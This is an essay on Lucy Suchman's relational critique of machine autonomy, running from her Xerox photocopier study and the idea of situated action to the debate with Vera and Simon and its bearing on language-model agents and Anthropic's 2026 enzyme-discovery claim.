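# Situated action and the relational critique of machine autonomy

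## What it means to say that a machine acts autonomously

The relational critique of machine autonomy is a position in anthropology and in science and technology studies, the field that examines how people make and use scientific knowledge and technical devices. Its proponents hold that no machine acts autonomously by itself. On this account, what looks like self-directed action by a machine is the product of people who set it up and check its results, an environment they have prepared for it, and a description of the outcome that leaves much of this out. The tradition goes back to the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, whose study of people using a "smart" photocopier at Xerox gave rise to the idea of situated action. According to this idea, people work out what to do in response to their circumstances, and a plan is only one of the resources they draw on. Many engineers and evaluators of artificial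 intelligence (AI) instead assume that autonomy is a feature that a system has to some degree and that tests can measure.

A claim from September 2026 shows how much room there is for disagreement about machine autonomy. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had discovered an enzyme system in DNA databases "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Bassi (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, published in Smithsonian magazine, that the AI had done this "mostly on its own". About 950 Claude agents worked for 21 hours, searching the genes around reverse transcriptases, a class of enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. They picked out a family that sits beside a row of repeated DNA units. CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing, was also first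 noticed as an odd repeat. Nobody yet knows what the new system does.

People did a good deal as well. Anthropic's researchers chose the class of enzyme, prompted the agents and ran the laboratory that tests what the agents report. Anthropic describes the aim as a kind of biology in which "agents collaborate with humans in every step of the process". Some biologists objected to the word "discovery". According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of MIT Technology Review's reporting, one widely shared post argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real work is establishing what it does. There was also a question of whether the find was new. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), in The Irish Times, reports that an expert at the University of Copenhagen had been sharing his team's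 research with Claude and thought that the finding matched their work. Anthropic denies having learned from his conversations.

### Four senses of autonomy

"On its own" could mean that nobody typed anything for 21 hours, that nobody told the agents what to look for, that the agents chose the question themselves, or that Claude deserves the credit. Evidence for one of these claims is rarely evidence for another.

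Running without human input for a time is the plainest sense. Somebody starts the system, goes away and comes back to a result. Hours and interruptions are easy to count, and if nobody stepped in, the enzyme search does well by this count. But a thermostat runs unattended for years. The clock also starts only when the researchers launch the system, so it misses whatever they did beforehand. (The "time horizon" that the evaluator METR publishes is a different quantity: it gives the length of the tasks an agent can finish, in the time they take a skilled person.)

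Pursuing a goal in situations nobody foresaw is more demanding, and it is where the enzyme researchers have their best case for autonomy. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain that conventional software for mining DNA databases sorts sequences by features someone has listed in advance. It misses any oddity outside the list, so these surveys end with a human expert looking through the data. They report that the session transcripts show Claude identified the new family by examining the DNA directly and recognizing the unusual repeats. The transcripts are much better evidence than a headline because they record the steps, but how strongly they support the claim of autonomy depends on how much the researchers' prompts had already narrowed the search.

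A third sense, setting one's own goals or norms, is the oldest. The Greek word behind "autonomous" described cities that lived under their own laws, and philosophers since Kant have used the term for people who govern themselves by principles they accept as their own. The enzyme agents did not set their own top-level goals, since Yoon and colleagues chose the enzymes and the purpose. At lower levels this is less clear. An instruction as loose as "find what is unusual" would leave a system to decide what counts as unusual and which candidate to follow up, and those are goals of a sort. Whether a system sets its own goals therefore depends largely on how finely one divides a goal into parts.

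Answerability is a relation between an agent and other people, who can ask the agent for its reasons, hold it to a rule, and blame or credit it afterwards. In the enzyme case, six people signed the paper, two of them handle the correspondence, and the company issued the denial when the Copenhagen biologist raised his question. But Anthropic's title gives the credit, the welcome part of answerability, to Claude. Much of the biologists' irritation seems to come from this. *Media Monitor* reports the complaint that AI companies could present their systems as tools, like microscopes or supercomputers, but instead insist that the systems make the discoveries.

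Soldiers are autonomous in that they cope with the unforeseen and are answerable for what they do, but other people set their goals. A thermostat is autonomous only in that it runs unattended. *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (Suchman, 2016), a briefing paper for a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons, describes autonomy as self-directed action, and in military life as action according to rule. Soldiers do not choose the war, and mostly they do not choose the mission. But no order covers every circumstance, so they have to judge how it applies to their situation, and they are legally accountable for that judgment.

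### Automatic and autonomous systems

Engineers commonly distinguish automatic from autonomous systems. Suchman quotes a version of this distinction from the US Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036*, a planning document for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. The department describes an automatic system as "fully preprogrammed". It can follow a given path and correct for small disturbances, as an autopilot does when a gust pushes an aircraft off its heading, but it cannot work out a path from a goal. An autonomous system can, and it has the distinctive "ability to be goal-directed in unpredictable situations". Both kinds operate without outside control, so the department separates them by whether they can cope with the unforeseen.

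Suchman objects that the line hides a difference between machines and people. For a machine to direct itself, human designers must first specify, without ambiguity, the conditions under which it should take each action. People direct themselves under conditions that no rule can specify in full. (The briefing goes on to argue from this that autonomous weapons cannot lawfully select human targets.)

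The quotation in the briefing leaves out two points that bear on this objection. The first is that a system that uses machine learning "can develop modified strategies" for itself, which complicates the claim that designers specify the conditions of action. Suchman answers in a footnote that learning systems still rely on data in formats that someone has specified. This was a fair answer for the target-recognition software of 2016, but it is harder to apply to a system that takes in ordinary language. The second point helps the critics. In the roadmap, an autonomous system chooses its behavior to reach "a human-directed goal", so the department never supposed that the machine's purposes were its own.

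The department's scale of autonomy has four levels:

| Level | Division of work between person and machine |
|---|---|
| Human operated | A person makes all the decisions |
| Human delegated | The vehicle performs functions such as engine control once a person switches them on |
| Human supervised | The vehicle can start actions itself, within the tasks a person has assigned |
| Fully autonomous | The vehicle turns goals from people into tasks and carries them out without human interaction |

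Even at the top level of the scale, people set the goals and can still step in, though perhaps late. The scale tracks how much human attention the machine requires. The department had a practical reason to care about this, since the Air Force was aiming for 65 round-the-clock drone patrols and estimated that they required 1,750 pilots. Its planners also warned that artificial systems lack the human ability to step outside a problem and reconsider it in light of the commander's intent, and may "fail, and fail badly" in situations they were not programmed for.

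Suchman accepts that automation comes in degrees but holds that a weapon is either autonomous or not. It becomes autonomous when its design no longer requires human control over the selection and engagement of targets. A supervised drone therefore ranks high on the department's scale but is not autonomous by Suchman's test, as long as the supervision is part of its design.

### How a language-model agent works

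The Claude agents in the enzyme search are language-model agents, a newer kind of machine. Each is built around a language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Developers first train the model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous quantity of writing. With only this training, the model can answer a question but do nothing further. To turn it into an agent, developers add a harness, which is ordinary software that runs the model repeatedly, gives it tools and memory, and sets its permissions. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to find out why a website rejects valid passwords.

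1. The harness sends the model a text that contains the request, the developer's standing instructions and a list of available tools.
2. The model returns some text of its own. Part of this may be a tool call, a passage in an agreed format that names a tool and its inputs, for example a command to open a certain file.
3. The harness reads the tool call, checks it against the permissions and runs it.
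4. The harness adds the outcome, such as the contents of the file or an error message, to the earlier text and sends everything back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats until the model returns an answer with no tool call in it, or until the harness reaches a limit on time or cost.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, reduces the cycle to planning, acting and observing, and does not count a system without this loop as an AI agent. Each result goes back into the model's input, so a failed attempt can lead to a different one, which brings such a system close to the Defense Department's idea of autonomy. The model itself only produces text, and the harness opens the file.

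Memory works in a similar way. A model keeps nothing from one run to the next, so it has only its training and the text that the harness sends. That text has a maximum length, called the context window. When a long job fills the window, the harness can replace the older material with a summary, and it can save notes to a file and load them in a later session. The index of the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, lists these methods under "compaction" and "auto memory".

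Several more of the handbook's entries concern permissions. A "deny rule" blocks an action outright, a "human gate" makes the agent wait for a person's approval, and the "bypassPermissions" setting lets the agent act without asking. Reid and colleagues observe that approval checkpoints of this sort govern an agent's autonomy, which they define as "the degree to which it can decide on and execute actions independently". A user can thus raise or lower the agent's autonomy, at least in the sense of running unattended, by changing a setting and leaving the model as it is.

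(Terms vary. Reid and colleagues keep "harness" for the software that runs the loop and call the tool and memory software the "scaffold"; other people use "harness" for both. "Scaffolding" also has a broader meaning, all the human-made support behind an agent's success, including the prompts, the prepared environment, the choice of task and the checking of results.)

A good harness around a weak model does not make a competent agent. Reid and colleagues attribute much of the recent improvement to a further stage of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers give the model tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, the program scores each one, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make outputs like those that scored well more likely. Nobody writes a rule for each situation,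 but people do choose the tasks and write the checks, which helps explain why agents are better at some kinds of work than others. Software suits the method because errors show up quickly. Agents struggle more with law, where a qualified practitioner has to judge the result, and with long-range planning, where there is no way to check that a plan was the best one.

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no standard definition of "agent", and the two companies they quote emphasize different things. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which leaves the goal with the user. Anthropic describes them as systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", which gives the models control over method. Neither definition requires an agent to set its own goals or to be answerable for its actions.

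### Where the autonomy lies

Suchman came to these questions as a researcher at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, where she spent twenty years before taking a chair in the anthropology of science and technology at Lancaster University. Her two books on the subject are *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) and *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007). Scholars in science and technology studies often watch engineers, operators and users and record who does what, including the work that official descriptions omit.

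Suchman takes the relational view that machine autonomy comes out of an arrangement of people, machines and descriptions, and does not reside in the machine. She calls it "a capacity enabled by particular configurations of people and technologies", where a configuration is an arrangement that makes certain actions possible, and she means this to hold for human autonomy too. She does not rule out an objective definition of autonomy, provided that it answers to agreed criteria. To understand the enzyme search, someone with this view would want to see the prompts, the choice of database and the laboratory.

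On the property view, autonomy is a measurable feature that a system has to some degree. Lassiter and Bent take this view and define autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance. They make it one of five measurable dimensions, along with interaction with an environment, learning, goal-directed behavior and consistency over time. The session transcripts and repeated trials under controlled conditions would be the natural evidence on this view.

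The attribution view is that agency is a status observers confer on an entity, not a feature of the entity. Reid and colleagues come close to this view in a note on their vocabulary. When they write that an agent "plans", they mean that it produces outputs people would associate with planning if a human had produced them. They don't fully adopt the view, since they still take the word to describe a pattern in the system's behavior. Someone who did would study how Anthropic, the journalists and the biologists came to treat Claude as a discoverer, or refused to.

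## The photocopier study and the idea of situated action

Suchman's relational view grew out of complaints about a photocopier. In the early 1980s, the staff who supported one of Xerox's large copiers reported that users found it "too complicated". The designers could not see why, since even an elaborate copier is a fairly simple machine. Suchman watched new users in offices for about 20 hours and saw that they really were confused, but she could not follow what was going wrong either. She decided she needed video recordings, so for her next study she filmed people using the same copier with a computer added to explain it to them step by step.

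Suchman (1985) reported the results in *Plans and Situated Actions*, her doctoral thesis in anthropology. Xerox printed it as a report, and it became the 1987 book of the same name. Much of it concerns human action in general, with the copier as a test case. Suchman reasons that anyone who designs a tool builds into it some idea of what its user will be doing, so one can test that idea by watching people use the tool.

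### The planning model

Richard Fikes, who designed the computer's help system, worked from what Suchman calls the planning model, which was then the standard account of action in artificial intelligence. In this model, an actor has to get from the present state to a desired one, and a plan is a sequence of actions for doing so. Each action has preconditions (what has to be true before the action is possible) and effects (what will be true afterwards), and the actions are ordered so that earlier ones bring about what later ones require.

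Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute began developing in the mid-1960s, had to find its way through several rooms and move objects between them. Its planning program, STRIPS, which Fikes wrote with Nils Nilsson, started from the goal and looked for an action that would achieve it. The program then treated that action's preconditions as new goals and worked backward until it reached the robot's current state. A companion program, PLANEX, monitored the plan's execution. It assumed that Shakey had made each planned move, added a margin of error to the estimate of the robot's position, and used the camera to check only when the accumulated error had grown large.

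The model also applies to communication. If people act by carrying out plans, then understanding someone means working out the plan behind their words or actions, and a machine that recognized its user's plan could respond sensibly. Some psychologists thought plans were the actual mechanism that produces behavior. George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram wrote in 1960 that a plan is, for an organism, "essentially the same as a program for a computer".

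Suchman accepts that people describe and explain what they do in terms of plans, but objects that this literature wrongly infers from this that a plan inside the actor produces the action. A driver who brakes when a child runs into the road acts on purpose but has formed no plan beforehand. Even a clear intention gives little indication of what a person will do to fulfill it. In an example Suchman takes from the AI researcher James Allen, turning on a light usually means flipping a switch, but in a basement it may mean tightening the bulb, and in an old house it may mean hitting the wall.

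She illustrates the alternative with the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin's 1964 comparison of European navigators with those of Truk (now Chuuk), in Micronesia. The European navigator starts with a course, charted by general principles, and tries to stay on it. If something unexpected happens, he changes the plan and then responds. The Trukese navigator starts with an objective rather than a course, and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of the water on the side of the boat. He can point to his destination at any moment, but he cannot describe his route.

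Suchman argues that all action, "however planned or unplanned", is Trukese, which is a stronger claim than saying that some people plan and others improvise. The European also has to deal with whatever wind and current he meets. Unlike the Trukese navigator, he has a chart that supplies a ready account of what he did, and it is easy to mistake that account for what steered the boat.

### Why instructions are always incomplete

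Suchman calls action seen in this way "situated action." The idea comes largely from ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology that Harold Garfinkel founded to study the everyday methods people use to make sense of the world and each other.

Garfinkel once told his students to write a short conversation on the left side of a page and, on the right, what the speakers had understood each other to be talking about. He kept asking for more precision until they gave up and complained that the task was impossible. In Suchman's reading, each explanation the students wrote itself needed explaining, so there was no finished body of shared assumptions for them to copy out. This was a problem for the many AI researchers of the period who hoped to give machines common sense by listing the knowledge behind ordinary actions.

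Instructions have the same property. Someone told to "place your original face down on the glass" must find the glass, decide what counts as the original and tell which side is the face. The writer can add more detail, but the reader still has to connect the new words with the objects in front of them. Suchman compares a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveler will be looking at it too. Similarly, a shopping list specifies what to buy but not which aisles to walk down or how to choose between brands.

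If words always leave this much out, people need a way to check whether they have understood each other. Here Suchman draws on conversation analysis, whose practitioners study detailed transcripts of recorded talk. They have found that people interpret each remark in light of the one before it. If someone asks "Are you coming?", the reply "I gotta work" counts as a no, even though it does not mention coming, because it comes where an answer is due. Silence there would also be significant, and the person who asked could fairly wonder what it meant.

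Misunderstandings are common in conversation, and speakers have routine ways of catching them. In a transcript that Suchman takes from Richard Frankel's work on medical interviews, a doctor asks whether a patient has ever had palpitations. The patient says no, and adds that their feet don't hurt but sometimes swell. The reply has the form of an answer, but the doctor can tell from it that the patient doesn't know the word. The doctor then describes a heart that beats very fast and a feeling of being unable to catch one's breath, and the patient, now understanding the question, says no again. The patient learned of the misunderstanding only when the doctor corrected it. Conversation analysts call this kind of correction repair.

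### The help system

The help system ran on a computer with a video display, which Xerox had attached to the copier. Fikes had encoded its rules about copying jobs as data structures in the programming language LISP. Users began by filling in a form on the screen, entering whether the original was bound, how many copies they wanted, and whether to copy onto one side of the sheet or both. The system combined these answers into a job specification, used it to select a plan, and presented the plan as instructions, one display at a time. The last instruction on each display was for an action that the copier could detect, such as closing a cover, putting paper in a tray or selecting Start on the screen, and the next display appeared when the user did this.

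To choose a display, the program began with the last step of the procedure and checked whether its requirements were met. If one was not, the program went back to the step that would meet it, checked that step's requirements, and so on, much like the backward search of STRIPS. This could make the system seem to remember things. One pair of users found that their original was larger than standard paper and restarted the job with the reduction feature on. Their document was still on the glass under a closed cover, and the system skipped the instructions for placing it and went directly to the Start button. It had no record of the earlier attempt, but the closed cover was enough to produce the right response.

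Later in the session the same method failed. The copier could make two-sided copies automatically only from loose sheets, so anyone with a bound document first had to make a loose master copy. The pair had made theirs, but the two-sided copies came out with the pages in the wrong order, and they tried again. Their form still said that the original was bound, so the screen told them to open the top of the copier and start on the bound document. They waited for the machine to register that they had already done this. Then one of them proposed lifting the top and putting it down again, because "Maybe it'll think we're done." Suchman notes that the trick would have worked if they had opened and closed a different cover. Finally, they went back to the form and changed the answer about binding to no.

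### Four columns

Suchman chose tasks that had given new users trouble, filmed people who had never used the system, and left them alone with it. Many worked in pairs, which she encouraged because two people sharing a task have to tell each other what they think is going on. The recordings therefore contain much reasoning that a person working alone would not have said aloud.

She arranged the transcripts in four columns. On the left are the users' words and actions that the machine could not detect, followed by the few actions that it could. On the right are the machine's displays and movements, followed by the designer's reasons for them. The two inner columns hold everything that passed between person and machine. Two of the troubles she analyzes look like this:

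| Trouble | Users, not available to the machine | Users, available to the machine | Machine, available to the users | Designer's rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Expect five copies, see one in the tray, ask each other what to do | Nothing that signals a problem | An instruction to open the cover and remove the original | The first page is copied; time to go on to the next |
| Garden path | Load one page of several, then ask whether the machine has copied only the first | Paper in the feeder; Start selected | Four copies and a message that the copies have been made | The job is complete |

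In the false alarm, a pair wanted five two-sided copies of a bound document. They first had to make a loose master by copying one page at a time on the glass, and then put the master into an automatic feeder, which would produce the five copies. An early display had explained this. After copying the first page, they looked in the output tray, and one of them said, "We're supposed to have 5 copies and we only got one." The other asked what they should do. The display showed the correct next step, which was to slide the cover to the right and remove the original, but this made no sense to them because they thought something had failed. Later they guessed that the machine would make the remaining four copies by itself, waited 11 seconds, and concluded that they would have to repeat the whole procedure five times. They had misunderstood how the procedure was organized, but they had operated the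 copier correctly, so their actions on the machine did not reveal the misunderstanding.

The garden path is the opposite case, a real mistake that went unnoticed. Another pair wanted four copies of a document of three loose pages. Earlier copiers had taken pages one at a time, and the users put a single page in the feeder. The display showed an instruction to load all the pages, though Suchman finds no sign that they read it. The sensors detected paper in the feeder, which was all the rule for this step required, and the next display showed the instruction to press Start. The copier made four copies of the one page. "So it made four of the first?" one user asked, and looked at the screen. Anybody who knew the copier would have recognized the mistake from that question. The screen showed that the copies had been made, and the user took this as a yes.

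She then replaced the first page with the second. The program, however, was at the stage of clearing the machine after a finished job. It detected a document in a feeder that should have been empty and displayed an instruction to remove the originals. As far as she could tell, she had just done so, and she was waiting for the machine to start on page two. The program could not continue until the feeder was empty, so the session stalled.

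The users read the displays much as they would have read another person's turns in a conversation. They took a new instruction as confirmation that they had done the last thing correctly, and a lack of response as a sign that they had left something out. When an instruction came back, they thought they should either repeat the action or correct it. These are sound inferences about people, but the copier could also return to an earlier instruction because the users had accidentally undone a step. Several pairs closed the whole hinged top of the copier, mistaking it for the small "document cover" inside, and the screen went back to the instructions for opening the top. One user admitted that, although the display had instructed her to slide something to the left, she had "just banged it down". Because a different instruction had then appeared, her partner thought they must have done what was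 required.

Users could also think the copier was more responsive than it was. On one tape, a user reads that she needs a part called the Bound Document Aid, and just as she starts to ask where it is, a picture of it appears. The display changed because the copier had finished setting its control panel, and it would have changed at that moment whatever she said.

### The asymmetry between user and machine

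Suchman explains the troubles by comparing the information available to the user and to the machine. The user had expectations from earlier copiers, the papers on the table, a partner's remarks, the contents of the output tray and a memory of the last ten minutes. The machine had a plan and the state of its sensors, so it had access to the user's behavior as if "through a key-hole".

The argument is that, to respond appropriately, a system has to interpret what the user is doing. Different actions can leave the same detectable trace. A sheet in the feeder, for example, may be a complete document or the first page of three. Whatever would tell them apart, such as the user's question about the first page, is in the column of things the machine cannot detect. The response will therefore be appropriate only if the designer has guessed correctly which action left the trace. If the guess is wrong,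 nothing in the system's state will show it, so the system cannot begin a repair. The user could begin one but has no reason to think anything is wrong. This is why misunderstandings that two people would clear up in seconds could bring a session to a halt.

People's skill at finding sense in things makes the gap harder to see. In another of Garfinkel's experiments, students asked a counselor in the next room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems, and the counselor answered at random. The students found coherent advice in the answers, and when one answer contradicted another, they assumed that the counselor had learned more in the meantime or had some deeper purpose. Suchman applies this to ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated a therapist by matching keywords. The conversation was intelligible mostly because its users interpreted it that way. The copier's users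 did similar interpreting, and when a session went well, it was easy to credit the machine.

At the end of the report, Suchman draws three conclusions about human interaction. People achieve mutual intelligibility, the ability to make sense of each other's actions, by working at it together on each occasion, even when it seems effortless. Face-to-face talk is highly sensitive to particular circumstances and has built-in ways of finding and fixing trouble. And every exchange takes place in a world that the participants take for granted and can both consult. The copier's designer had no access to the user's situation and had to rely on a description of it written in advance. Suchman regards the mismatch as unavoidable and does not blame him for it. She criticizes designers who treat the description and the action as the same thing, and so never study how they are related.

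In 1985 Suchman described plans as resources that people use to think about action, both before and after it. In *Talk with Machines, Redux* (Suchman, 2021), which publishes a 1986 conference talk with an afterword, she argues that carrying out a plan is situated action even when everything goes "according to plan", because no plan can specify all the abilities and judgments needed to apply it. A cook who follows a recipe to the letter, for example, still has to decide when the onions are soft. Suchman complains of a common misreading, that actions often don't go as planned and that only then do they call for situated action.

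### The reply from symbolic AI

The strongest response came from the tradition Suchman had criticized. Vera and Simon (1993) argued in *Situated Action*, published in *Cognitive Science*, that there was no conflict. Herbert Simon had a personal stake, since Suchman cites his 1972 book with Allen Newell as the seminal statement of the planning model.

Much of Vera and Simon's argument depends on their definition of a physical symbol system. Symbols are patterns that can stand for things. A symbol system stores these patterns in memory and has processes that turn sensory input into symbols, change the stored symbols, and turn some of them into movement. The definition doesn't require a plan. A sight can trigger an action directly, and a longer activity can be a constant exchange between perceiving, thinking and acting, with or without a strategy. Vera and Simon also grant that a system's internal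 picture of a real scene will be very incomplete and may be wrong. The Trukese navigator fits this definition because he perceives the waves and the stars, processes that information, and steers.

Vera and Simon divide their opponents' approach, situated action, into a "hard" and a "soft" form. The hard form is a method of studying people and machines in their full context. They place Suchman in this group, alongside Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, whose 1986 book made a similar case about computers. Vera and Simon welcome this research as complementary to the study of how people think, and they complain that its proponents never explain why the two should be incompatible.

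The soft form consists of AI programs that do little or no planning and keep only minimal representations of their surroundings. A well-known example is Pengi, which Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote at MIT in the 1980s. It played an arcade game by reacting to the current state of the screen, and it identified objects by their role in what the player was doing. Pengi showed that an AI program could act competently in a changing setting without planning first. It does not settle the argument over symbols, though, because a marker for "the bee that is chasing me" still represents something. Vera and Simon hold that the programs usually offered as examples of situated action are thoroughly symbolic and, where they lack representations, are unlikely to extend to complex tasks. They add that older symbolic systems already performed well in demanding environments under time pressure.

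Vera and Simon's dispute with Suchman is partly over a position she did not quite hold. They write that the situated view, in its extreme form, gives internal models of the world no causal effect on behavior. Suchman grants in her report that individual intentions and conventional meanings play a part in mutual understanding, and she calls the sources of intelligibility "not only cognitive, but interactional". But she also denies that plans are "the generative mechanism of action", which a reader could easily take to mean that plans do nothing. The view that plans are resources is more defensible. A resource, like a map, affects what people do without determining it, and Vera and Simon's own account of flexible, feedback-driven action leaves plenty of room for such plans.

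Suchman (1993) and William Clancey (1993) both replied in the same issue of the journal, Suchman in *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* and Clancey in an article also titled *Situated Action*. Clancey accuses Vera and Simon of a category error. He argues that the symbols in a program are descriptions that a person has written and can interpret, and that there is no reason to assume that processes in the brain are of the same kind.

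Vera and Simon were right, at least, about the scope of Suchman's argument. She had shown that one way of using symbols, matching behavior against a plan written in advance, breaks down in a characteristic manner, but not that every symbolic system must break down like this. Their definition of a symbol system, however, is so broad that it explains little about the copier. A system can meet it and still have no means of telling a one-page document from the first page of three. The practical difficulty was how a machine could get the relevant facts about its user, and calling the machine a symbol system does not make this easier.

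### What the copier shows about other machines

The recordings are very good evidence about the help system itself. They show, line by line, what the users believed, what the sensors registered and where the two differed. They do not show how often this happened, because Suchman analyzes selected sequences and gives no success rates. She also chose tasks known to cause trouble for people who had never used the machine, on the ground that beginners' difficulties reveal the work that practiced users no longer notice. This is reasonable for her purpose, but it means that the study cannot establish how well the system performed overall.

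Some of the troubles had local fixes. The form asked roughly how many images the user wanted to copy, so a device that counted the sheets in the feeder might have detected the garden path. Suchman anticipates this point and replies that a test for more than one sheet would be a substitute for hearing what the users said, and that other versions of the same problem would be harder to test for.

A more serious limitation is that the help system had very little access to the user's situation and also could not converse. It could not hear a question, ask one, or rephrase an instruction that had failed. The study cannot separate the effects of these two limits, but earlier research on human instructors, which Suchman summarizes, gives some indication. Julie Burke compared people who taught others to assemble a toy water pump face to face, by telephone, on audiotape and in writing. Instructors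 on the telephone could not see the pump or the learner, but they listened for the learner to confirm or repeat each instruction and adjusted the next one accordingly. Burke found that the difference between speech and writing mattered less than whether the two people could interact. A human expert can therefore manage with limited access to the learner's situation, as long as the two can interact. So some of the copier's failures were due to what the machine could do with the evidence it had, and better sensors alone would not have fixed them.

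The argument that plans and instructions are incomplete is more general and does not depend on the copier study. It comes from Garfinkel and the study of language, and it applies to everybody, so it cannot by itself separate people from machines. People manage with incomplete instructions because they can fill in the rest. Concluding that machines cannot requires the further premise that a machine has only the responses its designers specified in advance. This was true of the help system, for which Fikes had written every rule. It is much less true of a language model, which learns from an enormous body of text and takes the user's own words as input. Most of what Suchman's users said to each other, including the question about the first page, would move from the column for what the machine could not detect to the column for what it could.

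In the 2021 afterword, Suchman maintains that her argument still holds. She calls the abilities that every plan takes for granted "a profound, and unsolved, problem for computational machines", and sees little progress toward systems that can take part in social interaction. She wrote this before language-model agents came into general use, and only tests on such agents can show whether it is true of them. Her four columns suggest that the tests should record what the person meant and could see, how much of this reached the machine, and who noticed when the two differed.

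## Autonomy as the product of an arrangement of people and machines

Suchman's explanation of the copier's failures implied that engineers might improve the machine by giving it better sensors and some ability to understand speech. During the 1990s she turned to the question of whether a capacity for action is located inside a person or a machine at all, which better sensors could not settle.

In *Human/Machine Reconsidered* (1998), Suchman returned to machine agency ten years after her book. By then interactive computing had changed, and scholars in science and technology studies were arguing about whether things as well as people could be agents. She offered only "the beginnings of the argument", reconsidering the boundary between people and machines, partly in criticism of her own earlier position, without proposing a radically new one.

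Suchman published the full version in 2007 as *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*. She reprinted the 1987 text almost unchanged, because she thought its argument still held, and added new chapters. In these she asks when the difference between people and machines comes to matter to people, rather than whether they are the same or different, and "how the effect of machines-as-agents is generated". She also widens the unit of analysis to include the networks of people and things that produce a machine and keep it going.

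Applied to the copier, the first argument compares what the user and the machine can each perceive. The second also includes Fikes writing his rules, the managers who carried customers' complaints to the research center, and the advertisement in which a figure in a white lab coat assured buyers that they only had to press the green button. On this account, a "smart" copier is the product of all these people and of the users who work to make sense of its displays.

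Actor-network theory, whose proponents describe the contributions of people and things in the same terms, helped to change Suchman's approach. So did a set of close studies of people at work, many of them in hospitals. Her *Agencies in Technology Design* draws on Dawn Goodwin's study of anaesthesia. A patient arrives able to sustain their own vital functions. As the anaesthetic takes effect, that job passes by stages to practitioners, machines and routines, and afterwards it passes back to the patient. The patient communicates throughout, in the sense that the anaesthetist reads signs from the body and acts on them.

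Suchman summed up her position in a sentence that became the title of her interview with the media scholar Caja Thimm, *There is no such thing as a machine that acts outside of relations with humans* (Suchman and Thimm 2024). Her claim is compatible with machines acting, but not with their acting alone. The strength of the claim depends on what "relations" covers, which could be anything from a user pressing a key to everything that makes the action possible.

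In *Lucy Suchman in Conversation with Ana Gross* (Gross and Suchman, 2021), Suchman recalls that she had always thought about human-machine interaction relationally. Her photocopier study only partly supports this. She treated understanding between people as something they achieve together, but she treated the machine's poor access to the situation as a deficiency of the machine.

### Cuts and figures

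Suchman took the most abstract part of the new view from Karen Barad, a theoretical physicist who became a professor of feminist studies and philosophy. Barad starts from Niels Bohr's account of measurement in physics. In Barad's reading, the object and the apparatus that measures it form a single whole, and a different apparatus would divide that whole differently. Barad calls each division a "cut". Barad also replaces "interaction", which suggests a meeting of two already distinct things, with "intra-action", in which the things become distinct through the encounter. *Feminist Research at the Digital/Material Boundary* (Suchman, 2016) quotes Barad's conclusion: "Agency is not an attribute, but the ongoing reconfiguring of the world."

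One example in the same talk is Andrea, a civil engineer whom Suchman filmed in the late 1990s as she designed a highway interchange for a new bridge over the Carquinez Strait in California. Andrea had walked around under the site, sat through community meetings about it and read the reports. She used what she had learned to interpret the drawing on her screen, and the drawing let her do things to the interchange that she could not do by walking around or reading. The computer scientist Susanne Bødker had observed that people work "through" a program in this way until something goes wrong, when the program itself becomes the thing they are working on. The boundary between the engineer and the tool therefore depends on what is happening at the time.

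One can accept this without accepting Barad's physics. Barad holds that throughout nature, relations come before the things they relate, and argues for this from a contested reading of quantum mechanics. Nothing about Andrea's workstation depends on that reading. Much of Suchman's analysis needs only the more modest claim that people divide a situation into actors and tools, have reasons for dividing it as they do, and could divide it differently.

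Suchman took the idea of figuration from Donna Haraway, a historian of science. Haraway argues that all language, even the most technical, works partly through figures of speech and their associations. She also argues that a technology is a "materialized figuration", or such a figure in physical form. Anyone who builds a humanlike machine therefore builds in some picture of what a human is. In *Figuring Service in Discourses of ICT*, Suchman argues that the picture used in artificial intelligence (AI) has been of a rational, self-contained individual.

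Suchman (2019) gives an example in a handbook chapter that appeared in German as *Feministische Science & Technology Studies (STS) und die Wissenschaften vom Künstlichen*. The historian Alison Adam had reexamined Newell and Simon's 1972 book on problem solving, which they presented as a general psychology. Adam found that their subjects seem all to have been men, mostly students at Carnegie Mellon University, working on logic, chess and number puzzles. Newell later based Soar, a program meant to model thinking in general, on the same ideas. Adam argues that Newell and Simon had the burden of showing that their theory applied to people in general, and did not do so. Her criticism does not refute the theory, since students solving puzzles may think much as everybody does.

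The same picture shaped the "software agents" of the 1990s, programs that were supposed to sort a user's mail or book appointments without step-by-step instructions. Suchman compares them to Jeeves, P. G. Wodehouse's infallible valet. Their designers wanted an assistant that would act independently and also do exactly what its employer wished. Management theorists know that these aims conflict, because the more able delegates are to pursue their own interests, the less an employer can rely on them. Suchman thinks the goal was attractive because modern thought treats "separation and autonomy, rather than relatedness, as the mark of humanity", so a machine that visibly needed people would not have seemed humanlike.

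### Cog and Kismet

One might expect Suchman to have looked more favorably on the robots Cog and Kismet, which Rodney Brooks's group built at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in the 1990s. Brooks rejected the planning model, held that intelligence requires a body in the world, and welcomed the idea of situated action as support for his approach. Cog was a humanoid torso with electromechanical arms and cameras for eyes. Kismet, largely the work of Brooks's student Cynthia Breazeal, was a head with big cartoonish features that moved and made noises in response to what its cameras and microphones picked up.

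Kismet charmed journalists. TIME's *The Machine Nurturer* described how the robot cranes its neck and flaps its pink ears when it is "lonely" and spots a human, but acknowledged that physically it "isn't much of a robot".

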